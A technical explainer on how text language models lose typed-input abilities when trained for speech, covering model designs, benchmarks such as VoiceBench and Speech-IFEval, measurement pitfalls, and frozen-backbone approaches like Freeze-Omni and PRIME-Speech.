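# Preserving a language model's text abilities when it is trained for speech

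## How a text model is taught speech and what it can lose

A spoken language model is a language model that accepts speech, produces speech, or does both. Developers usually build one by taking a text language model that already answers questions and follows instructions, and training it further on recordings. The original text model is called the backbone. This further training often makes the backbone worse at things it did well before, even when the user types instead of speaking.

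One way to avoid the problem is to use a cascade, which leaves the text model unchanged. A speech recogniser transcribes the user's words, the text model answers the transcript, and a synthesiser reads the answer aloud. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, call this a strong baseline for many tasks. They argue for going beyond it because a transcript leaves out tone and emotion (sarcasm often depends on prosody), recognition errors carry through to the answer, and running several systems in series is slow. The cascade still performs well when only content matters. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, joined the recogniser Whisper to the text model Qwen2.5-7B. This cascade averaged 79.4% on six spoken tests of knowledge and reasoning, 2.2 points below the same text model reading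 typed questions. The best integrated model in their comparison, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, averaged 76.7%.

An integrated voice assistant relies on its text abilities for the content of its answers. According to Cuervo and colleagues, most recent systems generate text from the spoken input and then generate speech conditioned on that text, so an error in the text answer carries over into the spoken one. Recordings alone could hardly supply the same knowledge. *Preserving Speech-to-Text LLM Capabilities in Speech-to-Speech Generation* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Microsoft backbone trained on 5 trillion text tokens (words or pieces of words) and 2 million hours of speech. Cuervo and colleagues found an average of about 0.32 seconds of speech per text token in their own data. At that rate, the 2 million hours are equivalent to roughly 22 billion text tokens, less than half a percent of the text.

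### Two designs

In the simpler design, the backbone takes in speech and answers in text. *Voxtral* (2025) describes two open-weights models from Mistral AI that work this way. A user might ask one of them "Which river runs through Cairo?", which takes about two seconds to say. The recording is first converted to a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. A speech encoder derived from Whisper turns the spectrogram into 50 feature vectors a second, so about 100 for this question. The backbone cannot use these vectors directly because they are not in the same space as its ordinary inputs, which are embeddings, one learned vector for each text token. A small network called the connector (many papers call it an adapter) shortens the sequence by a factor of four and maps it into the embedding space. The backbone then processes the resulting 25 or so vectors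 much as it would process 25 text tokens, and writes "The Nile". This count leaves out the padding that Voxtral adds to bring short recordings up to 30 seconds.

The connector has only 25 million of the 4.7 billion weights in the smaller Voxtral model. A typed question skips the encoder and connector and goes straight to the backbone, so in this design, training can change how the model responds to typed questions only if it changes the backbone's weights.

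The other design lets the backbone speak as well, by adding sounds to its vocabulary. In *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training*, Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2025) built such a model from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. They sorted the output of a speech encoder into 10,000 clusters and gave each cluster a code. A stretch of sound becomes a string of these codes, called speech tokens, which the backbone reads and writes like words. The model must learn an embedding for each new token during training.

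Here the model receives the question about Cairo as a string of speech tokens. It first writes the transcript of the question, then the answer in text, and then the answer again with text and speech tokens alternating: the word "The", its speech tokens, the word "Nile", its speech tokens. A network called a vocoder then converts the speech tokens into an audio waveform. Hsiao and colleagues report that training often had trouble converging without alternating text and speech tokens.

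Speech also takes far more tokens than text. *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Fun Team, gives typical rates of 25 speech tokens a second against about 3 text tokens. At those rates, roughly nine in ten tokens in an answer that alternates between text and speech encode sound, so a backbone trained on such answers is mostly trained to predict sound rather than text. Some developers therefore use a separate network, often called a talker, to generate the speech. Hu and colleagues point out that a talker usually works from finished text or chunks of text, which loses some of the close timing between thought and speech that a single stream provides.

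### The training tasks

| Task | What the model receives | What it must output |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | An instruction and a recording | The transcript |
| Speech synthesis | An instruction and a written sentence | The sentence as speech tokens, often alternating with its words |
| Spoken question answering | A spoken question | A text answer; in a model that speaks, the answer in speech tokens too |
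| Preference training | A request, spoken or typed | An answer of the kind that a judge or a reward ranks above the alternatives |

Developers usually teach speech recognition early because it ties sounds to words, and they often train only the connector at first. Mistral did so for the first pass over Voxtral's training data, and *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes a similar opening stage, which trains a connector so that a frozen text model can transcribe speech. The backbone's weights stay fixed in such a stage, so its text abilities are at risk only once later training changes them.

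Developers make most data for spoken question answering by having a synthesiser read written questions and answers aloud. Mistral found that training with synthetic voices alone left Voxtral weak on real speech, particularly accented speech. The model's typical error was to transcribe the user's question instead of answering it, a habit carried over from its transcription training.

Preference training comes last and works on whole answers. For Voxtral, Mistral sampled two answers to each request, replaced the recording with its transcript, and ranked the answers with a text-only reward model, so the training rewarded what an answer said. The Fun team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and included real recordings. It wanted the model to handle real voices robustly, follow spoken instructions about emotion and style, and fit its replies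 to the speaker's mood.

### Why the backbone forgets

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities through training on new data. The relevant test for a speech model is to give the original text model and the version trained for speech the same typed questions and compare their answers.

The cause lies in what the training objective contains. In recognition, synthesis and spoken question answering, developers ordinarily minimise

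L(θ) = − Σ log P_θ(rᵢ | p, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁),

where θ stands for the trainable weights, p for the prompt, r for the required response, and the sum runs over the speech examples. Typed conversation appears nowhere in it. Suppose that some change to the weights improves the transcription of audiobooks and also ruins the model's ability to answer in exactly three bullet points. The loss falls, and training makes the change. Nothing in the objective aims at harming text behaviour, but the same weights serve both purposes and no term penalises the harm.

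In the version that Hsiao and colleagues trained without any countermeasure, accuracy on typed factual questions fell from 70.0% to 14.3%. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format, the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction fell from 67.1% to 9.2%. The steepest drop came in the synthesis stage, which trains the model only to recite text and never to answer questions. Question answering recovered slightly in the next stage, whose targets include text answers again. This is an extreme case, from a setup that fully retrained the embeddings, the output layer and the last five self-attention layers. Released models tend to lose much less.

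A collapse on that scale does not necessarily mean that the knowledge has vanished from the weights, because some of it can come from output habits. *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR* (2026) reports text-only tests of models adapted for live speech recognition. On the text of a Japanese corpus, two baseline models placed 52% and 78% of their probability on special recognition tokens that don't occur in ordinary writing. After the researchers discarded those tokens and rescaled the remaining probabilities, every adapted model still predicted text much worse than the original, so output habits explain only part of the damage.

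Mismatched data is the other common explanation. According to *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis* (2025), the large difference between speech and text data often leads to forgetting, which degrades reasoning and instruction following. Speech corpora cover few subjects. Cuervo and colleagues sorted two of the largest public ones into 64 domains and found them concentrated in a handful. But when the same team trained on synthetic speech made from a broad collection of web text, with the ordinary loss, forgetting was slightly worse. This suggests that wider subject matter does little to preserve a model's behaviour on typed input when the training objective doesn't address that behaviour.

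The losses are also uneven across abilities. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several speech models with the text models they were built from, using VoiceBench, a collection of tests that exists in typed and spoken form. With typed input, LLaMA-Omni scored well below its original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on factual knowledge (down from 76.6 to 57.9) and instruction following (down from 76.7 to 51.0). Its score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 on one multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning but rose from 72.5 to 79.3 on another. Its score for refusing harmful requests changed little, from 96.5 to 98.5. An average over such tests can therefore hide a large loss in one ability, such as the one-third drop in instruction following.

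A model trained for speech can also lose its ability to hold a conversation over several turns, which is hard to relearn from speech data. Hu and colleagues note that realistic multi-turn spoken dialogue is costly to collect and that training on long audio histories is unstable. They rely on the backbone's existing ability to track a dialogue in text.

### Lost abilities and abilities that speech does not reach

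A speech model that answers a spoken question badly may have lost the ability it needs, or it may still have that ability and answer the same question well when it is typed. In the second case, the speech input does not put the backbone in the state that the written words would. Papers call this second failure misalignment or modality inequivalence. Wang and colleagues measure it as the drop in the same model's score when a question is spoken instead of typed. Here, "text-speech gap" means that drop. Cuervo and colleagues use the term more broadly, for the difference between the original text model's performance on typed questions and the speech model's performance on spoken ones, which also includes forgetting.

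Two models in the study by Cuervo and colleagues show why a spoken score alone can't distinguish forgotten abilities from ones the model fails to use when questions are spoken. On typed questions, GLM-4-Voice averages 69.9%, 13.6 points below the text model it started from, and Qwen2-Audio averages 69.2%, only 2.2 points below its own. On spoken questions, GLM-4-Voice drops a further 6.5 points and Qwen2-Audio a further 15.5. Most of GLM-4-Voice's loss is therefore forgetting, while Qwen2-Audio still has most of the abilities it started with but often fails to use them when questions are spoken.

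Freeze-Omni is an even clearer case because its developers never changed the backbone's weights, so forgetting is impossible. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Freeze-Omni scored 23.4 on spoken instruction following, while its backbone scored 56.4 on the typed version.

Refusals can fail in this second way too. LLaMA-Omni refused 98.5% of harmful requests when they were typed and 11.4% when they were spoken. It did not necessarily comply with the other 88.6%. Its spoken scores on the two multiple-choice tests were 25.9 and 27.5, where guessing gives 25, so it may often have failed to understand the request and given a muddled reply, which also lowers the refusal rate. Testing refusals only with typed requests would have missed this drop, whatever its cause.

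Developers try to preserve a model's text abilities in several ways. *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* (2026) lists three: mixing text-only examples into the speech training (text replay), limiting weight changes to a small low-rank correction (LoRA), and adding new layers while keeping the original ones fixed. Arora and colleagues add training on answers that the original text model wrote. Others freeze the backbone, expose it to speech training in stages, or blend the trained weights with the original ones afterwards.

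## Measuring how much text ability survives

A speech model's score on spoken questions reflects both forgetting and the text-speech gap, so Wang and colleagues use three scores on the same questions to separate them. They score the original text model on the typed questions (T1) and the speech model on both the typed questions (T2) and the spoken versions (T3). T1 − T2 measures forgetting, and T2 − T3 measures the text-speech gap.

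Their overall scores on VoiceBench, out of 100, give these results:

| Speech model | Original text model | T1 | T2 | T3 | Forgetting | Text-speech gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.43 | 74.26 | 37.51 | 7.17 | 36.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.81 | 78.60 | 75.08 | 4.21 | 3.52 |
| MiniCPM | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.81 | 74.77 | 71.04 | 8.04 | 3.73 |
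| Mini-Omni2 | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 46.24 | 41.10 | 31.32 | 5.14 | 9.78 |
| Freeze-Omni | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 79.14 | not run | 54.72 | 0 if the backbone is unchanged | 24.42 |

LLaMA-Omni loses 43.9 points between T1 and T3, and more than four fifths of that loss is the text-speech gap. It would still be a poor voice assistant even if it had kept all its text ability. Qwen2.5-Omni loses only 7.7 points, slightly more than half of which is forgetting. MiniCPM scores almost twice as high as LLaMA-Omni on spoken questions but loses slightly more to forgetting.

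Some papers report the comparison as a ratio, which again mixes text ability with speech understanding. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) reports a recovery rate of 91.76% for Qwen2.5-Omni on two multiple-choice tests. The model averages 71.30% when it hears the questions and 76.17% when it reads them, and dividing the first by the second gives 93.6%. The published rate instead matches 71.30% divided by 77.70%, the original text model's average on typed questions in Wang and colleagues' data. The rate therefore appears to be T3 divided by T1, so a method could raise it by improving speech understanding alone.

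### What goes into a VoiceBench score

*VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) contains seven sets of prompts. Two consist of open-ended questions (199 and 200 in the version that Wang and colleagues use), and GPT-4o-mini grades the answers from 1 to 5. Another has 553 factual questions with reference answers. MMSU, with 3,074 questions, and OpenBookQA, with 455, are multiple-choice tests. The last two are 345 instruction-following prompts from IFEval and 520 harmful requests from AdvBench.

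The published totals match a plain average of the seven scores, with the 1-to-5 grades multiplied by 20. Each set therefore has equal weight whatever its size, and scores on the two open-ended sets can't fall below 20. As with LLaMA-Omni, the average can hide a large loss in one ability. Qwen2.5-Omni shows 4.2 points of forgetting overall but 11.5 on instruction following, where the score falls from 71.2 to 59.7.

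Chen and colleagues left mathematics, coding and long instructions out of VoiceBench because people rarely speak them to an assistant. That is reasonable for a test of voice assistants, but speech training can also damage those abilities. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), the report on an NVIDIA model that handles text, images and audio, compares the model with its text backbone. The score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, falls from 78.3 to 77.3. The two largest losses in the comparison are in competition mathematics, which falls from 89.1 to 82.1, and coding, which falls from 68.3 to 63.2.

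### Separating instruction following from hearing

If a user says "answer in capital letters" and the model replies in lower case, it may have ignored the instruction or misheard it. *Speech-IFEval* (Lu, Kuan and Lee, 2025) removes most of this ambiguity by giving the instruction as text and using the recording only as the material the instruction applies to.

The researchers start with an ordinary speech task, such as a recording with the typed instruction "Transcribe the speech," and add a constraint unrelated to the sound. In the first group of test items, the model must reply only in capitals, wrap the reply in double quotation marks, or put it in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. A program checks only the constraint, so a wrong transcript in capitals passes. The second group calls for creative writing with a minimum length, a required word or bullet points. The third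 requires step-by-step reasoning, which GPT-4o judges because no simple rule can check it. The instruction-following rate is the average of the three groups' scores. SALMONN, an early speech model built on the text model Vicuna 13B, scores 37.41, 61.25 and 12.00 on the three groups, for an average of 36.89.

That figure needs a reference, because some text models follow instructions better than others to begin with. Lu and colleagues run each recording through the recogniser Whisper and through two other networks that label the speaker's emotion and gender. The original text model receives the transcript and labels as text, along with the same instruction and constraint. The forgetting rate is then the relative difference

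Δ = (rate of the speech model − rate of the reference) / rate of the reference.

SALMONN scores 36.89 and its reference model, Vicuna 13B, scores 74.07, so SALMONN's forgetting rate is (36.89 − 74.07) / 74.07, or −50.2%. DeSTA2, which was trained on answers written by its own text model, scores 89.23 against 92.53 for Llama3-8B-Instruct, so its rate is −3.6%.

DeSTA2's small overall change of −3.6% includes a much larger drop on the JSON constraint, from 90.8 to 64.4, while its creative writing and step-by-step reasoning hardly change. The drop may not matter for casual conversation, but a developer who connects the model to other software will notice it immediately.

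The forgetting rate also isn't quite the same as T1 − T2, because the speech model has audio in its context during the test while the reference has text. The audio might disturb the model's handling of a typed instruction, so a model with an unchanged backbone could still score below its reference. Δ is best interpreted alongside a run with typed input only.

The test is most useful for exposing models that follow instructions poorly despite having an excellent word error rate. This usual measure of speech recognition is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the correct transcript. Qwen-Audio-Chat has a rate of 2.49%, as good as the dedicated recogniser in the reference pipeline, but follows only 33.0% of instructions. SALMONN has a rate of 2.64%. When the researchers add formatting constraints, the two models' error rates rise to 26.25% and 18.48% on the same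 recordings. Qwen2-Audio-Instruct transcribes almost as well (2.73%) but never produces valid JSON on request. Its accuracy at naming the speaker's emotion drops from 67.5% to 39.5% when the request includes a formatting rule. Weakening SALMONN's LoRA correction when the model runs restores most of its instruction following but makes it worse at the speech tasks.

### Finding the right original model

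T1 means little if it comes from a model other than the one that was then trained for speech. The Qwen-Audio models were built from Qwen-7B, a base model without instruction tuning, and learned to follow instructions during speech training. Lu and colleagues therefore give them no forgetting rate. Wang and colleagues compare Qwen2-Audio with Qwen-7B-chat and find a drop from 68.30 to 64.54. But both models were trained from Qwen-7B, so the 3.8-point difference compares the results of two courses of instruction tuning and doesn't measure how much of an earlier ability Qwen2-Audio lost.

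Documentation can be wrong as well. DiVA's developers describe a speech model with a frozen Llama-3-8B backbone. Cuervo and colleagues examined the released weights and concluded that they seemed to come from Llama-3.1-8B, though they didn't match that model exactly either. On typed questions, the released DiVA averaged 3.0 points below Llama-3.1-8B, whereas a frozen copy should have shown no loss. Released models should therefore be tested for forgetting even when their backbones are reported as frozen. This includes Freeze-Omni, for which Wang and colleagues left T2 blank.

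A cascade built on the original text model is a convenient stand-in for T1, but its recognition errors can lower the score. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 76.7 on typed IFEval prompts and 69.5 on Whisper's transcripts of the same prompts read aloud. If the cascade were the reference, a speech model could lose seven points on IFEval and appear unharmed. Speech-IFEval is less affected because the text model receives the constraint as typed text. On one test in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026), a cascade scored 7.5 points higher than Qwen2.5-Omni did when listening directly, but on another it scored lower. The paper cautions that a cascade changes both the question's wording and how it reaches the text model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of recognition errors.

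### Scores that move for other reasons

Guessing scores about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, so a small drop near that level can mean a large loss of ability. On typed MMSU, Mini-Omni2 scores 27.1%, down from 30.2% for its original model. That is a drop of 3.1 points, but the original model was only 5.2 points above guessing, so Mini-Omni2 has lost roughly 60% of the ability the test could detect. If a model already scores no better than guessing, the test can't detect any further loss.

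Some models score close to chance because of the prompt format. Cuervo and colleagues noticed this with small models and DiVA when the question listed the answer options. They wrote a second version in which the model continues the text with an answer, and they reported whichever format worked better for each model. On spoken MMSU, DiVA gets 25.8% in the tests by Chen and colleagues and 36.1% in those by Cuervo and colleagues. The synthetic voice and the number of worked examples also differed, so the format may not account for the whole difference. Whatever the cause, scores from different papers shouldn't be subtracted from each other.

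Formatting probably also explains LLaMA-Omni's apparent gain of 6.8 points over its original model on typed OpenBookQA. Chen and colleagues gave the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same questions in two forms. It scored 72.5% on the typed originals and 81.5% on Whisper's transcripts of spoken versions, which GPT-4o had reworded for reading aloud. Transcribing a question doesn't add to the model's knowledge, so it is more likely that the typed layout led the model to answer in ways the scoring rule failed to recognise. LLaMA-Omni's gain is smaller than this 9-point difference, so it is poor evidence that speech training taught the model anything about science.

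Scores from different graders can differ by even more. For the factual questions, Chen and colleagues used both an automatic matching method, PANDA, and a GPT grader. When a cascade built on GPT-4o was given typed questions, PANDA marked 63.5% of its answers correct and the GPT grader marked 94.4% correct. For the Llama cascade, the figures were 77.8% and 75.4%. The Llama cascade therefore ranks higher under PANDA, but the GPT-4o cascade ranks higher under the GPT grader. VoiceBench averages the two scores.

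Using a language model to extract the answer before scoring introduces a different bias. When Lu and colleagues compute word error rate, GPT-4o first picks out the part of the reply that looks like a transcript and discards greetings and explanations. This gives a fair measure of speech recognition, but it hides the failures to follow instructions that forgetting produces. Strict extraction has the opposite fault, because it marks a correct answer wrong when the format is wrong. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* reports an extreme case in which Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with the audio than with text alone on 2,420 reasoning questions about speech. Clues in the sound and the format of the model's answers both contributed to this gap.

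The word "forgetting" can also refer to lost audio skills. *X-OPD* (2026) reports, in its analysis of catastrophic forgetting, that ordinary fine-tuning cuts a model's score on the MMAR test from 71.3% to 60.3%. MMAR consists of questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds, so the drop is evidence of lost audio skills but doesn't show whether typed conversation was affected.

### How small a loss a test can detect

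Qwen2.5-Omni scores 0.66 points above its original model on typed OpenBookQA. With 455 questions, that is three more correct answers.

The uncertainty in measured forgetting is easy to estimate when both models answer the same questions. If b is the number of questions that only the original model gets right, c the number that only the speech model gets right, and n the total, then forgetting is (b − c) / n, with a standard error of about √(b + c) / n when the true loss is small. If exactly one of the models is right on one question in ten, a test with 345 items, the size of VoiceBench's IFEval set, has a 95% margin of about ±3.3 points. Narrowing the margin to ±1 point takes about 3,800 items, and MMSU is the only part of VoiceBench close to that size. The 11.5-point fall in Qwen2.5-Omni's instruction following is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of one or two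 points on the smaller sets could be.

Cuervo and colleagues use a more sensitive measure that doesn't depend on right and wrong answers. They feed ordinary text to both models and compare the probabilities that each assigns to every possible next token:

F = Σ D_KL( Q(wᵢ₊₁ | w₁, …, wᵢ) ‖ P(wᵢ₊₁ | w₁, …, wᵢ) ).

Q is the original model, P is the speech model, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Across training runs on public speech recordings, F predicted about three quarters of the variation in accuracy on typed questions, even though that accuracy changed only slightly. This makes F a good early warning during training, but it is harder to interpret as a final result. A model that starts to open its replies with "Sure" instead of "Certainly" raises F without losing any ability, and F doesn't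 show which ability has changed. The evidence also comes from one 3-billion-parameter base model whose accuracy was measured with multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't show whether F predicts changes in instruction following or refusals.

### Conversations and refusals

Nearly all of these tests consist of a single question and answer. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) tests current models on longer exchanges, using 354 conversations in ten languages. The model receives the user's turns as either recordings or exact transcripts, and earlier assistant replies are text in both cases. Another language model then checks the final reply against specific requirements, such as still obeying an instruction from several turns back. A conversation counts as a success only if the reply meets all of them.

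Of the six main models, Meta's Muse-Spark 1.2 has the highest average when given transcripts (64.0%) and the lowest when given speech (32.4%). Gemini 3.1 Pro falls from 63.0% to 54.4%, and Qwen3.8 Omni only from 60.9% to 60.2%. The drops for Muse-Spark and Gemini are far larger than the uncertainty estimated by repeatedly resampling the conversations.

Much of Muse-Spark's difficulty is with audio from earlier turns. When the researchers replaced that audio with the model's own transcripts and left the latest turn as audio, its success rate rose by 20.1 points. Replacing only the latest turn raised it by 6.2 points. Earlier turns contain more audio in total, which may partly explain the larger gain. A single-turn test would have missed the problem with earlier turns.

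Qwen3.8 Omni's results also changed on more items than its tiny drop suggests. With speech, it failed 11.6% of the memory requirements that it had met with transcripts, but it made up for most of these losses by meeting others that it had failed with transcripts. Some turnover of this kind would occur if a model answered the same transcript twice, so the study would need to repeat the typed run to tell how much of it speech causes. The study measures T2 − T3 in conversation. It doesn't test for forgetting, which would require running the original text models on the same transcripts.

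Refusals need spoken tests as well as typed ones, as LLaMA-Omni showed. Every speech model that Wang and colleagues tested with typed prompts still scored above 92 on AdvBench, including those that lost much of their ability on other benchmarks. The scoring also relies on stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which a model may produce as readily when it misinterprets a request as when it correctly identifies the request as harmful.

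### Judging a claim of "no degradation"

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) claims that the Qwen team's model, which handles text, images, sound and video, performs on text "without degradation" relative to text counterparts of the same size. The larger version, Plus, scores below Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct on 12 of 14 typed tests, level on one and above on one, with an average loss of 1.4 points. The largest fall, from 62.0 to 57.0, is on a test of long documents. Most of the differences are small enough individually to be noise. But if each were a coin toss, a split this lopsided in either direction would occur about once in 300 tries. The tests overlap in content, so the true odds are less extreme, but a small general loss is the more likely explanation. The report gives no text model of the same size as the smaller version, Flash, so readers can't check the claim for that version from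 its table.

The earlier *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) calls text ability "on par" with a text-only counterpart, but accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU-Redux falls from 89.3% to 86.6%, which means a quarter more wrong answers. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) claims only that text ability is comparable to that of similarly sized text models. That may well be true, but measuring forgetting requires a comparison with the specific model it started from, Qwen3.8-Next. Because its multimodal training also included 1.1 trillion tokens of text, even a proper T1 − T2 shows only the net result of learning and forgetting.

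These losses are small compared with the collapses in early speech models. Still, neither the Qwen3.5-Omni nor the Nemotron text comparison includes a refusal test, and their multi-turn tests are tool-use tasks rather than open conversation. A reader could judge a claim of no degradation with the following:

1. T1 and T2 for every test separately, with the exact starting checkpoint, the same prompts and the same scoring. If the starting point was a base model, the fair comparison is a copy that received the same later tuning without the speech data.
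2. T3 on the same questions, and a cascade built on the same text model. Together they show how much of a poor spoken result comes from forgetting and whether a simpler system would have done better.
3. Typed tests of rule-checked instructions, difficult reasoning or code, conversations of several turns, and refusals. The refusal test needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones, or a model that refuses everything gets full marks.
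4. The number of questions and runs, with b and c for each typed test. Two models can have equal averages and still fail on different things.
5. A measure of the speech ability that the training was for, such as word error rate or the quality of the generated voice. An untouched text model has no forgetting at all, and it can't hear.

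## Freezing the text model

Freezing keeps every weight of the backbone fixed while the new speech parts train. The error signal still passes back through the backbone to the connector, but the optimiser updates only the connector and any other parts the developer has added. For a typed prompt x and backbone weights W, the probability P_W(y | x) of each possible answer y is therefore the same before and after speech training. Forgetting, T1 − T2, is zero on every typed test.

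Freezing the model's weights preserves its text behavior only if the model processes typed prompts exactly as it did before. Developers can break this condition without changing any of the original weights. For example, if they add speech tokens to the backbone's output vocabulary, the new tokens take some probability away from words, because the model normalizes its scores over the whole vocabulary. Developers can avoid this by using a separate output layer for speech or by blocking speech tokens when the model should write text. They must also keep any prompt vectors trained for speech out of typed requests.

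Freezing the text model can prevent a large loss of text ability. In *Symbiotic Architecture for Post-Hoc Audio Extension of Frozen Language Models*, Kubo, Sun and Tang (2026) added audio input to a small text model, Qwen3-0.6B, in three ways. In one version, they trained a LoRA correction to the backbone on a mixture that was 90% audiobook transcription. That version's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 57.8% to 2.0%. The two versions with a frozen backbone kept the 57.8% score by construction.

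Freezing the text model doesn't ensure that it can answer spoken questions. A connector turns a recording a into a sequence of vectors v(a), and the model then computes P_W(y | v(a)). During text training the backbone received only token embeddings, and the connector's vectors generally don't match any of them. The connector must be trained to produce vectors to which the fixed backbone responds well, and this doesn't always succeed. For example, the frozen variant of the speech model VoiceTextBlender kept its text scores but failed at spoken questions.

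Later changes to the text model can expose the same weakness. According to *Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields* (2026), if a developer teaches a speech model a new fact through text alone, the model may answer correctly when a user types the question but fail when the user speaks it.

### Freeze-Omni

In *Freeze-Omni*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) added speech input and output to the text model Qwen2-7B-Instruct without changing its weights at any stage. They trained the input and output components separately.

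The listening side took three steps:

1. They trained a speech encoder as an ordinary speech recogniser, using 110,000 hours of transcribed Chinese and English.
2. They attached the encoder to the frozen backbone through a connector that delivers 12.5 vectors a second. The encoder and connector trained together until the backbone could write out the transcript. A few trainable vectors in the input told the backbone which task to do.
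3. They took 60,000 typed conversations, had the backbone write new answers, and had a synthesiser read the questions aloud. The encoder and connector now stayed fixed as well. Only a short trained prompt, placed before each spoken question, learned to make the backbone answer the question instead of transcribing it.

The speaking side was also trained in three steps. The team first trained a codec, a network that turns sound into speech tokens and back, at 40 tokens a second. They then trained a speech decoder on about 3,000 hours of synthetic speech to predict speech tokens from text tokens. In the third step, they added a small network that reads the backbone's hidden states, the vectors passed from layer to layer. Using these states fitted the decoder more closely to the backbone's way of writing. In one decoding setting, it cut the share of wrong characters in the resulting speech from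 4.64% to 3.65%, and adding another network at the decoder's input reduced it to 1.69%.

The listening and speaking sides were joined without retraining the backbone. The connector passes input to the backbone, and the decoder starts producing speech once the first chunk of text is ready. After each chunk of incoming audio, a small classifier on the last layer predicts whether the user is still talking, has finished, or is interrupting. This classifier was trained during the third listening step. The first sound comes an average of 0.745 seconds after the end-of-turn signal. The developers estimate a delay of about 1.2 seconds in real use, including network delays.

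They tested the result on three sets of factual questions. The comparison below includes Moshi, a speech model whose developers trained all of its weights, and Helium, the text model it was built on.

| Model and input | Web Questions | Llama Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, typed | 45.13% | 77.67% | 63.93% |
| Freeze-Omni, spoken | 44.73% | 72.00% | 53.88% |
| Helium, typed | 32.3% | 75.0% | 56.4% |
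| Moshi, spoken | 26.6% | 62.3% | 22.8% |

Freeze-Omni concludes that its model has the same level of intelligence in speech as in text. That is fair for Web Questions, where the gap is 0.4 points, but hard to accept for TriviaQA, where it is 10. Because the text model's weights are unchanged, the whole gap comes from how speech reaches it. Recognition errors probably account for some of it, since the model gets 9.8% of words wrong on the harder half of a standard audiobook test, and one misheard name can lead to a wrong answer. The scores count only the written answer, so they leave out mistakes by the speech decoder.

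Factual questions may also be the easy case, since Freeze-Omni's gap on instruction following, described earlier, was much larger. An exact word count or required format is lost more easily than the topic of a question, and a short prompt was the only part trained to answer spoken requests. Nobody has tested whether Freeze-Omni would have done better with a larger trainable part.

### PRIME-Speech

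Freeze-Omni has to wait for a chunk of text, split at sentence boundaries, before it can speak. PRIME-Speech, built by Hu and colleagues at Microsoft, removes that wait by generating speech from the middle layers of its backbone. The backbone, Phi-4-MM-7B, already accepts speech and answers in text. Freezing it preserves the abilities it has now, but doesn't restore any text ability it lost when it first learned to process speech.

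At each step, the backbone computes a hidden state at about two thirds of its depth. From there the computation splits. The remaining backbone layers produce the next text token as they always did, while a new ten-layer network, the audio post-decoder, produces speech tokens from the same state. The team chose this depth because an analysis of the layers found the most information about tone there, with the meaning still intact. The post-decoder's input is a simple sum,

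h_mix = h_mid + e_text + r_audio,

where h_mid is the backbone's current hidden state, e_text is the embedding of the previous text token, and r_audio is the average embedding of the speech tokens from the previous step. The text token now being computed isn't in the sum, so the two branches can run at the same time.

The probability of a whole answer then splits into two factors:

P(text, speech | input) = P_backbone(text | input) × P_audio(speech | text, hidden states).

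Only the second factor contains trainable weights, about 2 billion of them. The backbone also never receives the speech tokens as input, so a badly spoken syllable can't affect the rest of the text answer.

In speech-to-text use, PRIME-Speech scores almost the same as its backbone: 66.2% against 66.5% on BigBench-Audio, a test of spoken reasoning, and 80.45% against 79.33% on a set of multi-turn conversations. An unchanged computation should give identical scores, but the second difference is only two turns out of 179, and small differences in how the tests were run are the most likely cause. Accuracy falls more when the model speaks its answers and a recogniser transcribes them for grading, from 66.2% to 63.4% on BigBench-Audio and from 79.0% to 74.4% on Llama Questions.

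The team also trained two versions with LoRA corrections to the backbone on the same data. On BigBench-Audio they scored 53.8% and 53.0% in text, about 13 points below the frozen system, and on Llama Questions about 70%. Their scores on two other factual tests and on translation fell by only one to two points, so a developer who had checked only those might have missed most of the damage. The LoRA versions also generate speech differently, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. Every question was spoken, so the lower scores could come from lost reasoning or from worse understanding of speech. But the LoRA versions' spoken answers score almost the same as their text answers (53.25% against 53.75% in one of them), so the weakness is already present in the answers before they are spoken.

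Long conversations needed a separate fix, which was to reset the audio side's memory with each reply while the text side kept its memory of all earlier turns. When the audio memory accumulated across turns too, the first two turns still sounded acceptable. By the third turn, the word error rate between the speech and its text was 65.6%, and from the fifth turn on no spoken answer was correct. With the reset, 73% of answers from the fifth turn on were correct and the error rate was 1.5%. The frozen backbone kept track of the conversation in both cases, so the failure came entirely from the new audio side.

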